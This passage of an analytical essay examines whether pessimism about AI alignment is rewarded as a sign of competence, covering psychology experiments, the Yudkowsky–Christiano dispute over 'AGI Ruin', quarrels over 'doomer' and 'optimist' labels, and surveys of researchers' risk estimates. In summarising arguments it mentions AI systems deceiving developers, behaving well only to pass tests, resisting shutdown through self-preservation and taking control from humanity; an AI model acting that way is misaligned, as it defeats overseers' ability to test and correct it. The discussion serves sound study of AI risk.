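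In Study 5, 68 people compared the texts from Study 1 and said which author seemed more competent, more honest and more pleasant. They again judged whoever wrote the warning to be more competent, but also less pleasant. Their overall judgments of honesty were no different from chance, although they did give the warning about the trek some credit for honesty. This is surprising because the texts supposedly came from employees describing their own company's product. A warning about one's own product looks like a statement against interest, and the honesty ratings should have been higher if people gave much credit for such statements. These ratings are also the closest that any of the experiments came to measuring independence, the other quality that pessimism about alignment is supposed to signal.

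Boyer and Parren suspect that the effect would be at least as strong for more serious threats, but they did not test this. They also suggest that people rarely test warnings, so someone who gives false ones may continue to seem competent. For example, people who avoid the leeches never learn whether the leeches burn. Long-range forecasts about alignment are also hard to check, but that is because they can't be proven wrong for a long time.

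### Believing the message

Audiences may also believe bad news more readily, whatever they think of the speaker. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) wrote two logically equivalent versions of each of ten facts, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. For example, one version might give the percentage of people an activity harms, and the other the percentage who benefit from it unharmed. Participants saw only one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 7.

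Among 202 volunteers, the average rating was 4.74 for hazards and 4.34 for benefits. A repeat with 977 people gave 4.59 and 4.16. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation, and neither depended on any single statement. The large sample and successful repeat make this the most solid result of the group. In the second study, people who saw the world as dangerous believed hazards slightly more than others did. An audience already worried about AI may therefore be more receptive to warnings than the public is, but the association was very weak.

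Fessler and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing people to smoke detectors. A false alarm wastes a little time, while a missed fire can kill, so it makes sense to build a detector that goes off too often. They argue that evolution similarly biased people towards believing in hazards. They also found that hazards outnumbered benefits by about three to one in 220 urban legends, and by about one and a half to one in 219 supernatural beliefs from around the world.

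The argument applies fairly well to a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, but less well to an estimate of how long a research agenda will take. A funder who wrongly believes that an agenda needs 20 years may abandon the one most likely to finish in time, so this kind of false alarm can do serious harm. Someone who is right to take warnings about AI seriously therefore has no similar reason to favour longer research estimates.

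### Findings that point the other way

People sometimes prefer the more optimistic forecaster. Jiwa, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, had 158 participants play a series of lotteries that each had a 50% chance of paying 20 cents. Participants never saw the results, but they could choose one of two "psychics" to predict each result, after seeing how each had done on five example lotteries. If both had been equally accurate, participants tended to choose the one who had predicted more wins. Those who then heard more optimistic predictions believed they had won more often, and were more confident about it.

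In a second experiment, other participants rated how strongly they believed a single psychic, and did not find optimistic psychics more credible. People apparently chose to listen to optimists because good news is pleasant, and became more optimistic without thinking the optimists more reliable. An alignment researcher could likewise gain respect but lose listeners by being gloomy, and a study that measured only respect would miss the loss of listeners.

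Accuracy mattered far more than optimism in the first experiment. When one psychic had a better record, participants overwhelmingly chose that psychic, and a model that left out optimism best predicted the choices of 46% of them. Amabile's students and Boyer and Parren's participants had no such record to judge by. If audiences rely on tone mainly when they lack better evidence, the effect should be fairly large in alignment, where few long-range predictions can be checked yet, and should shrink as more of them can be.

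Audiences may also fail to allow for an adviser's known leanings in the way the models assume. In *The effect of evaluator reputation on feedback acceptance* (2014), a University of Memphis thesis, participants completed a task and received made-up feedback on their social awareness from an experimenter they believed to be either a hard or an easy evaluator. The thesis predicted that feedback would have more influence when it went against the evaluator's reputation, much as Calvert's argument about biased advisers implies, but the results did not support this. This is weak evidence about funders, because people may treat feedback about themselves differently from technical advice.

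People who credit gloomy speakers with ability may also be wrong to do so. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht found in four studies that lay people tend to think cynics are smarter than others. But in data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, they found that cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic competence. Cynicism here means believing that people act out of self-interest, which is different from believing that a technical problem is hard. An alignment researcher can be pessimistic because they understand the problem better than their critics do, and a correlation in the general population is not evidence against that.

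### From lay readers to alignment researchers

The experiments make it plausible that some audiences give pessimists some credit for competence. They provide almost no evidence on whether researchers' estimates shift as a result, or whether those estimates are wrong. How well even the competence finding applies to alignment researchers depends heavily on the audience. A journalist or member of the public who knows nothing about two researchers except what each has just said is in much the same position as Boyer and Parren's participants. A colleague who has read both researchers' papers probably has less need to judge them by their tone.

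Expertise may not remove the effect entirely. Students in Amabile's study thought negative reviewers were cleverer even when the positive review had better content, so tone can still influence people when the arguments are good. But the students had no particular knowledge of the books and no reason to judge the reviewers accurately, whereas a funder who backs the wrong researcher loses money and time.

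The content of the statement also matters. "This training method could teach a model to hide its errors" is a specific warning that someone can act on, like the one about the hard disk. "Alignment will take decades" is closer to the remark about the complicated manual. This evidence suggests that researchers who want to seem competent would do better to describe specific ways a system could fail than to lengthen their estimates of how long alignment will take. If they do this, the reward for pessimism could produce many warnings without changing those estimates.

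A more direct test would be inexpensive to run. Alignment researchers and funders could each read one research proposal and rate its author's competence and independence. Half would read a version that gives the time to success as 10 years, and the rest would read an otherwise identical version that gives it as 20. Each person should see only one version, because Study 4 suggests that showing both side by side might create the effect the test is meant to detect.

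## Public disputes over MIRI's pessimism and "doomer" norms

Nobody seems to have run such a test on alignment researchers. The closest substitute is their public arguments, many of which are about MIRI. These arguments are good evidence of what people said and how readers responded, but much weaker evidence of why people said it.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting failure

On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong, the forum he founded, that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, that nobody else was on course to, and that doubling humanity's chances of survival would only take them "from 0% to 0%". Because of the date, some readers wondered how much of the post he meant. After checking with Yudkowsky and Soares, a MIRI colleague replied that the title and the last answer were jokes and the zero was not literal,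 but that Yudkowsky believed the rest. MIRI's other researchers were also pessimistic, though their answers to an earlier staff survey varied widely.

The post includes a rule for discounting hopeful estimates. In a complicated and untested field, Yudkowsky wrote, a scheme that seems 40% likely to work has no real chance, and one that seems certain to work, even to him, has perhaps a 50% chance. He compared alignment to rocket prototypes and computer security but gave no data for either figure. He meant the rule for people judging their own ideas. A funder who applied it to other people's estimates would penalise honesty, because an admitted 40% chance would count as zero while a claim of certainty would count as 50%.

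Yudkowsky also rejected shading estimates, arguing that if good people lied, even to keep others calm, nobody could learn anything from what good people said. He did care how pessimists came across, and advised against wailing in the streets because it would make their view look foolish, but he did not suggest changing the estimate.

Yudkowsky gave his technical reasons two months later in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points. He sets a low bar for solving alignment, which is that anyone survives, and he does not claim that it is impossible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, and with unlimited retries researchers could work out the same answers within a century. His main worry is that they will get only one try with a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and that they must succeed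 before a less careful developer builds one. Many of the worst problems may first appear in systems that powerful, so good results with weaker ones would be a poor guide. For example, an AI might start deceiving its developers only when it was capable enough to succeed.

Much of this pessimism comes from the deadline. In the lognormal model used earlier, an agenda with a median completion time of 100 years has about a 1% chance of finishing within 10 years, even with unlimited retries.

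### Newcomers, veterans and the "real" problem

In the last part of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a pattern in which bright-eyed young scientists ignore the warnings of cynical veterans, find the problem harder than they expected, and become cynical veterans. He also quotes the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which predicted a significant advance in AI from one summer's work. Yudkowsky argues that this optimism does little harm in most fields, but that the first big failure in alignment would leave no one alive to become a veteran, so researchers should adopt the veteran's outlook now.

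This is a sound argument for correcting researchers' optimism about their own agendas. If you can predict which way you will revise an estimate, you should revise it now. But the argument doesn't establish how large the correction should be, and it depends on the assumption that researchers haven't already made one. Someone who has already doubled an estimate because projects usually overrun should not double it again after reading about the veterans.

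Yudkowsky is harsher about the wider field. He writes that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. He adds that a core alignment researcher must be able to write a list like his unprompted, which apparently nobody else had done, and that reading his list and agreeing with it is not enough.

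This is the closest MIRI came to saying openly that pessimism is a sign of competence, though merely agreeing that alignment is hard earns no credit. Finding a new obstacle could be a costly signal, but outsiders need a way to recognise a good answer. Yudkowsky says that funders can't tell good alignment work from bad unless he is looking over their shoulders. A funder who accepted that could not independently check his judgments of other people's work.

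### Christiano's reply

Later that month Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Yudkowsky had previously called Christiano one of the few people even trying to have foundational ideas, while adding that the ideas were all wrong.

The agreements are substantial. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, that many alignment projects make no progress on the main difficulties, and that no current plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of changes. He also agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it. He mostly disagrees about how much follows from these points.

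| Yudkowsky's point | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| Alignment has to work on the first critical try. | True, but researchers can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. |
| Many problems will appear only after AI can deceive its developers. | Researchers can study deception in advance, and if they solve it they can then study the rest. |
| Humans can't check whether an AI's plan is safe. | In almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. |
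| MIRI failed to find a coherent design for an AI that would let people shut it down. | This is little evidence that the goal is unworkable. |
| A world that was going to survive would have a plan by now. | Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have an accurate picture of what successful plans look like. |
| Nobody else wrote such a list. | Other people had different priorities, and an ARC report describes at least ten difficulties of similar severity. |

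Christiano says he mostly states these disagreements without arguing for them, so a reader who can't judge the technical questions is left with two experts' opinions. But some of his replies are about how to estimate the difficulty of research, and a reader can judge those without knowing much about AI.

MIRI's failure to solve alignment is only weak evidence that the problem is extremely hard if MIRI would probably have failed at a moderately hard version too. A funder might initially think alignment is equally likely to be moderately hard, so that a large field could solve it in time, or extremely hard. If a small team like MIRI would fail 95% of the time in the moderate case and 99% of the time in the extreme case, its failure raises the probability of the extreme case only from 50% to 51%. If the team would instead have solved the moderate version half the time, its failure raises that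 probability to 66%. Christiano argues that MIRI probably couldn't solve most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so his view is much closer to the first calculation.

Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky moves too quickly from "this technique doesn't solve the problem" to "research on this technique won't help". To show that a line of research will fail, someone has to show that no version of it will work, including versions researchers haven't thought of yet. An objection to today's version is much weaker. An expert could plausibly make only correct criticisms and still overestimate how long success will take. Hopeful researchers can make the opposite mistake of expecting a better version before the deadline just because someone might find one.

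Christiano concludes that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but makes assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He accuses Yudkowsky of overconfidence but does not suggest that he is exaggerating to impress anyone. He also offers to compare predictions, which would test Yudkowsky's judgement whatever his motives.

### How readers responded

Christiano's reply received 889 points on LessWrong, more than any other post in a long list of those linking to *AGI Ruin*, which suggests that the forum didn't simply reward pessimism. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for the forum's review of 2022, received 172. But points measure general approval, and Christiano was already well known, so the scores don't show how the same readers would have treated a stranger or someone who thought alignment was easy.

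Attention and agreement may also have gone to different people. The person who shared Christiano's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, thought it stated their own views well but lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's post. They were broadly glad that Yudkowsky's rhetoric drew attention to an important topic. A journalist or funder who learned of the dispute second-hand would probably have heard more about the gloomier side.

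In the comments, Christiano put the risk of humans losing control in this way at about 20%. One reader, who had guessed between 30% and 90%, was relieved. This is only one person, but if the most pessimistic people state their numbers and others don't, readers may overestimate the missing numbers because they guess from the ones they have seen. The average of published estimates would then also be too high, even if every estimate were honest.

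### Disagreement that people kept to themselves

Another comment on Christiano's post led to a more direct discussion of social pressure. The commenter had privately listed disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it came out and was pleased that the list largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. He thought something similar had happened among pessimists, because the tone of the whole discussion had shifted so quickly once he became the first to say that everyone was going to die.

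Several people told Yudkowsky that his manner was part of the problem. One said that people would stop proposing ideas after reading a respected leader's long, angry post about how useless everyone else's work was. Another said that anyone who disagreed with him or other well-known users had to meet a much higher standard to get a hearing. Others gave more ordinary explanations. One critic of *AGI Ruin* hadn't expected a written reply to be useful, and another commenter thought that the usual reasons for not publishing mattered more than fear of high-status people.

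At least two people had disagreements they didn't publish. Fear plausibly explains some of this silence. Several commenters said they felt it themselves, but nobody counted how many people did. If Yudkowsky and his critics were both right, public discussion went from sounding too hopeful to sounding too gloomy within a few months, because pessimists were holding back before April 2022 and some of the people who disagreed with him were holding back after June. The same people could have been responding sensibly to local norms both times.

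### MIRI gives up on its own research

MIRI's public pessimism followed a failure in its own research. MIRI originally aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In 2017 it began an ambitious new research programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

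In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It continued some technical research but had become more pessimistic that this would succeed unless policy provided more time.

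The announcement also gives a more hopeful reason, which is that the public and policymakers had taken the idea of extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and at a US Senate forum Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still called the situation bleak, but a little less so than a year earlier.

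One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, published a dissent in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that stronger technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She disagreed about strategy, but didn't say that alignment was easier than her colleagues believed.

### An admission against interest, or a way to keep its standing?

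MIRI's admission of failure looks like a statement against interest, because donors had given it money and researchers had given it years of their careers in the belief that it could do this work. An organisation that cared only about its reputation could have kept publishing papers and calling each one a step forward, which is what Yudkowsky accuses other groups of doing.

A less generous reading is that extreme pessimism made MIRI's failure look less bad. If alignment is moderately hard, MIRI did badly, but if nobody can solve it in time, MIRI did as well as anyone could have and was among the first to notice. After producing few technical results, its leaders moved into public debate, where they had a large audience.

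The timing is some evidence against the idea that the pessimism was an excuse. According to the MIRI colleague who explained the "Death With Dignity" post, Soares was already quoted in 2014 as giving only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. That was before he ran MIRI and three years before the research programme that failed. His estimate rose above 10% for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and then fell again. Someone feigning pessimism would have had little reason to become more hopeful. However, this account comes from a colleague and partly from Soares himself.

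MIRI's larger audience is also weak evidence about its motives. The audience arrived in 2023, after the bleakest posts, and MIRI says it was surprised. Success could still have encouraged MIRI to maintain its stance, but an organisation sincerely looking for the most useful thing to do would also have shifted its strategy towards the work that was going well.

MIRI has claimed both that its own research failed and that nobody else will succeed in time. The first claim deserves extra credence because admitting failure damages MIRI. The second does not damage MIRI in the same way, and since 2024 it has supported MIRI's case for an international halt. A funder should therefore treat the admission as strong evidence about MIRI's own agenda, but give MIRI's forecast for everyone else's agendas only the weight that its arguments and record support.

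### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that an AI which understands what its testers want could behave well in order to pass, so good behaviour in tests can't prove that it is safe. This argument would be just as good even if he had written the list to impress people, because readers can follow it without trusting him. The same is true of a hopeful argument from someone paid by an AI company.

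The letter would matter more for claims that readers can't check. When Yudkowsky says that the chance of success is close to zero, or that almost nobody in the field is doing real work, much of the evidence is his own judgement. Readers who learned that he would have said these things whatever he believed should stop counting them as evidence, but should not count them as evidence for the opposite. A funder who thought there was a 50% chance that the problem was extremely hard should stay at 50% after hearing "extremely hard" from someone who always says it.

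Motives can distort a debate even when every argument in it is good. If people look harder for reasons to worry than for reasons to hope, they will find more reasons to worry, and a reader who checks each one carefully will still get a lopsided view.

### The quarrel over "AI optimists"

In late 2023 the researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose launched a website called AI Optimists with an essay, *AI is easy to control*. According to a response, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, the essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The response's author was much more pessimistic but welcomed the essay as substantive, and complained that personal attacks were becoming more common on both sides.

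Soares responded with *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), which he wrote after skimming the essay. He argued, among other things, that having access to an AI's internal numbers is very different from understanding them, and that an AI could know what humans want without caring about it. His verdict was "unimpressed". Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay. He said its point about access, for example, was that developers can use it to shape a system's behaviour without understanding how the system works inside. Pope speculated that Soares had matched the essay to arguments he had already dismissed and then repeated his stock answers.

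Soares said that he had only skimmed the essay, but Pope inferred that Soares was relying on stock answers, and labelled this as speculation. If Pope is right, an estimate could stay too pessimistic without any signalling, because the person never takes in the arguments that might change it. Optimists can also fail to take in arguments against their estimates.

Soares's post, under the username So8res, has a score of −17 on a copy of the Effective Altruism Forum. Voters may have objected to the skimming or the tone rather than the conclusion, but Soares, a leading pessimist, got no visible credit there for dismissing a hopeful argument.

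The argument in the comments on *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* soon turned to the word "optimist". Belrose had referred to "the Optimist community", and one commenter asked her not to create a new tribal division. The commenter thought most people who had considered the effects of advanced AI, from academics to forecasters, did not see themselves as part of an optimist or pessimist community. Another commenter also disliked the "AI optimism" brand but accused the first of "playing dumb". This person said the effective altruism and rationalist communities were plainly pessimistic, and that the optimists' name was a reaction to that.

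The first commenter answered that people did not identify as pessimists and probably were not pessimistic in outlook. The commenter cited several well-known figures, including Christiano and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had written the essay *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* in March 2023. The commenter also mentioned an unnamed researcher who believed they had made a breakthrough and would solve alignment, and said that some of Pope's and Belrose's arguments had led people to rethink their positions, which would be less likely if pessimism were a condition of membership.

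Much of this dispute depends on which estimates people compare. Christiano's 20% risk estimate is optimistic beside Yudkowsky's near-certainty and very pessimistic beside Pope and Belrose's 1%. A community in which 20% counts as hopeful can honestly deny being uniformly gloomy even if outsiders, just as honestly, call it pessimistic, and neither description shows whether 20% is too high.

Whether pessimism is an identity also matters because people who belong to a group defined by a belief may lose friends or standing if they drop it. The list of comparatively hopeful insiders is some evidence that people can express moderate views without being pushed out. It is much weaker evidence about people who put the risk at 1%, and in this case those people started their own group.

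### Objections to the word "doomer"

The word "doomer" blurs mood and forecast, as "optimist" does, but the problem is worse. One commenter in the thread said that people confuse a hopeful temperament with a hopeful forecast. Because cheerfulness is generally a good trait, they slide into thinking that it is also good to believe disaster is unlikely. "Doomer" encourages the opposite mistake, which is to treat a pessimistic forecast as a symptom of a gloomy mood. It also groups someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20% with someone who puts it at 99%, which may be why Alexander used two sets of brackets in his title.

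Belrose said elsewhere that she and Pope used "optimism" to mean the belief that alignment is easy, along with some ethical and political values. This definition is clearer than treating optimism as a temperament, but it combines a technical claim with a political one, so someone who thinks alignment is easy and wants strict regulation would not know whether to join them.

The objection has merit in a dispute about accuracy, because an insult can change what people say without changing what they believe. A researcher has a reason to report a lower p(doom) to avoid being called a doomer, or a higher one to avoid looking naive. MIRI's explanation of the "Death With Dignity" post raised a similar worry. Its author objected to what sounded like a demand that people meet a higher standard before sharing a high p(doom) than a low one. The critic replied that they had wanted only an explanation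 of why Yudkowsky had become gloomier.

### Sempere on social pressure

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has given one of the more specific accounts of pressure towards pessimism. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk from AI by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, which gave a fairly low number. Soares had argued that this method was biased, and Sempere felt that people in his social circle expected him simply to accept the objection. He would have preferred to give some weight to the objection and some to the possibility that catastrophe really does require several things to go wrong.

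The choice of method greatly affects the estimated risk. If a catastrophe requires six steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the total risk is 26%. If the estimator was too cautious and each step really has a 90% chance, the risk is 53%. Soares also framed the question the other way round, with several problems that would each be enough to cause disaster. If there are three such problems, each with an independent 50% chance, the risk is 88%. Someone who feels unable to question the preferred framing therefore has little influence over the resulting estimate.

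Sempere was also concerned about which arguments people hear. He thought a small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case for AI risk, and that no comparable group had spent as long developing the case against it. A member of his forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders outnumber full-time critics and usually seem to have the better answers. The comparison doesn't show that the defenders are wrong, and Sempere's colleagues also offered counterarguments.

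He also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often came to believe the risk was higher, and he suspected that community leaders there treated high estimates as the rational ones. He had been involved with a rationality camp run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and he quoted a CFAR cofounder, who had since left, as saying that its workshops had a half-hidden aim of making participants afraid of AI and perhaps recruiting them for MIRI-type projects.

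Sempere observed people's estimates rising and felt pressure himself, but the claim that pressure caused the rise is an inference. People who move to the Bay Area often go there to work on AI, and they meet experts who know more than they do, so some would have raised their estimates anyway. Sempere acknowledged that he was reacting to a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that he understood imperfectly and that perhaps nobody still held. He also wrote that putting his unease into words might have led him to rationalise it. The camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and tried to fix some of the problems.

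He also resisted the pressure, putting the risk of doom by 2070 at about 10%. His account is good evidence that some people in some circles felt pushed towards higher risk estimates, but it concerns p(doom) and is little evidence of how long research agendas will take.

### Soares on courage

In 2025 Soares described the opposite pressure. He argued that many people who fear AI catastrophe understate their fear in public because they are ashamed of it, and that listeners notice the shame and take the danger less seriously. He advised people to state their views plainly, as if those views were sensible.

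This and Sempere's account could both be true, because the audiences differ. A researcher might feel naive admitting to a 10% risk estimate at a party in Berkeley but foolish admitting to a 50% estimate in a government office. Anyone collecting public statements would need to know where each was made before deciding whether to adjust its estimate up or down.

When Soares attributes mild language to shame, he is again inferring a motive. People who use mild language with officials may be hiding their alarm, may be less alarmed than Soares supposes, or may think mild language works better. His impressions from conversation don't show which explanation is right. He also leads an organisation that wants more people to speak out, which gives him a reason to believe many silent people agree with him.

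His argument gives people less reason to admire pessimists for their bravery. MIRI's experience in 2023 suggests that the public often reacts well to blunt warnings. If so, speaking bluntly is less risky than nervous speakers expect, and it is a weaker sign of independence than it looks.

### Pinker's thesis

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the broadest version of the claim about credibility, extending Amabile's finding to critics of society. He thinks people mistake pessimism for moral seriousness, so critics who say society is in decline seem deep and caring, while people who point to progress seem complacent.

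Amabile's experiment supports Pinker's claim about how audiences react, at least for reviews. His claim about critics' motives is less certain, because a critic who sincerely believes in decline and one who enjoys sounding wise can write the same article. His thesis would also explain why people keep making gloomy claims whether or not those claims are true, so it cannot show which of them are false.

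Pinker's case against pessimism about society rests on long records of life expectancy, poverty and violence. He uses his account of motives only to explain why people hold on to a belief that he thinks those records refute. Nobody has a comparable record for the alignment of systems more capable than humans, so someone who applies that account to alignment researchers' pessimism is explaining a mistake without first showing that they have made one.

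## What alignment researchers say in surveys

Public arguments mostly show what outspoken people think. Surveys also reach researchers who rarely post, and anonymous respondents have less reason to worry about how they sound. The main drawback is that people who survey alignment researchers usually ask how likely a catastrophe is and rarely ask how long the research will take.

### Risk estimates from AI safety leaders in 2026

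In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The mean is higher partly because nine of them put the probability at 70% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Any pressure attendees felt to give a particular number didn't bring their answers close together.

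The question also covers several different outcomes. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or no human values survived.

An estimate of this kind is very weak evidence about time to success. The respondents' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033, about seven years away. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Suppose that a catastrophe can happen only if alignment research hasn't succeeded by 2033. Someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks failure would certainly be catastrophic must give the research a 75% chance of success in time. In the lognormal model used earlier, that implies a median time to success of about 3.6 years. The same 25%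 risk implies a median of seven years if they think failure has a 50% chance of being catastrophic, and about 18 years if they think the chance is 30%.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25) and, with 59 people, just short of statistical significance. Differences in when people expected AGI accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

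The organisers also asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, which came a little closer to asking about the state of research. Respondents could choose up to three areas, and only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. On a separate question, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of misaligned AI taking over. They might think alignment is going well, that technical work is hopeless, or that other areas are more neglected. In memos written for the meeting, attendees disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced some worrying behaviour, while others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned.

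Several commenters on the results objected to the choice of attendees. One said the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a cluster of organisations, given them memos by central members of that cluster, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. This commenter guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the cluster, including MIRI's and that of campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee judged that about half of the five were decently represented.

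These selection effects could raise or lower the average. A meeting about existential risk attracts people who think the risk is high, but a shortage of people who share MIRI's views would lower the average.

Another reason for caution is deference, which Garfinkel blamed for some people's excessive fear of AI. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024 with 17 AI safety experts, four of whom complained that people in the field did not think enough for themselves. One suspected that many were deferring without realising it. If deference made the errors in 59 estimates correlate with one another at only 0.1, the average would be about as reliable as an average of nine independent estimates. The interviewer invited people from MIRI, but none were available, so the interviews don't include replies from some of the field's leaders whom these complaints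 concern.

### Safety researchers and other AI experts

Field's survey allows a comparison with AI experts who don't work on safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

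| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

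The gaps are large, but the averages in the first column come from very few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and each of their averages is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge.

None of the nine statements is about how long alignment will take. The one about turning AIs off is probably the closest to a question about how difficult alignment is, and safety researchers firmly rejected it. They were also much more likely to believe that existing methods could produce AGI, so part of their greater concern may come from expecting AGI sooner.

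Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. He concludes that explanations of AI safety should start with its basic concepts. That would help if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. The correlation doesn't show how much each effect contributes, or whether the experts who know the vocabulary make better forecasts.

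### What researchers think their colleagues believe

A researcher who wants to sound credible has to guess what other people will find credible. In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own interest in alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their own views and their guesses about other researchers' views. The invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers*, described the survey as anonymous and offered a charity donation for taking part. Respondents rated statements beginning "I think", and later rated the same statements as descriptions of what the community believed.

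The alignment researchers surveyed were not hopeful about the field as a whole. When asked whether current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, they most often answered "somewhat disagree". *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) also reports that respondents generally did not think existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well, and that they misjudged their colleagues' views on several questions.

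| Subject | Respondents' own views | Their predictions of colleagues' views |
|---|---|---|
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not particularly hopeful |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Colleagues would generally expect it |
| Whether making AI more capable is incompatible with alignment research | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Whether alignment should draw on more disciplines | More than 55% agreed | A lukewarm response |
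| Most promising research | Tests of models and study of their inner workings first, theory last | The same order |

The first two rows are the most relevant. Respondents thought their colleagues were less hopeful about progress and more likely to expect AGI soon than they really were. Researchers who adjusted their public statements to match this imagined consensus would sound gloomier than their colleagues really were. Those statements would make other researchers surer that the consensus was gloomy. The pattern could persist even if hardly anyone privately held the gloomy view.

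The results don't show that anyone made such an adjustment, and there are other explanations for the mistaken predictions. The most pessimistic people may be the most visible, as they may have been in the dispute over *AGI Ruin*. Rob Bensinger of MIRI noticed that in his 2021 survey, people who gave high probabilities of disaster left many more substantive comments than people who gave low ones. Own-agenda optimism could also produce the pattern, if respondents expected more progress from their own work than from other people's.

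Respondents' low opinion of the field is compatible with their hope of progress, because research can advance significantly without solving the problem. A journalist could accurately report either that alignment researchers doubt the field is on track or that they are more hopeful than their colleagues think.

AE Studio did not ask respondents how likely their own agendas were to succeed. The closest questions were about general outlook, such as whether the respondent saw the glass as half full. About 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and Berg and colleagues found a group of extremely optimistic people among these leaders. Still, leaders are the people most likely to write funding proposals, so the estimates that funders see may start out more optimistic than the field's average.

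The sample is open to dispute. One commenter on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the report, had abandoned the questionnaire because it was long and asked about things they didn't care about. They suspected that the people who finished it were relatively junior, and that some had not been fully candid with a for-profit company they didn't know. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

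Some answers do seem to vary with seniority. Another reader calculated from the data that around 75% of respondents who had never published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with around 55% of those who had. The gap suggests that a survey with more junior respondents could make the field look more alarmed, although support for a pause isn't an estimate of how difficult alignment is.

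### Two surveys with very different averages

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran a survey nine months before Bensinger's. Both surveys went to people working on long-term risks from AI, and several organisations were on both mailing lists. Respondents gave a mean risk of 40% in Bensinger's survey and 23% in the earlier one.

| | Bensinger | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
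| Date | May 2021 | August 2020 |
| Replies | 44 of about 117 | 75 of 135 |
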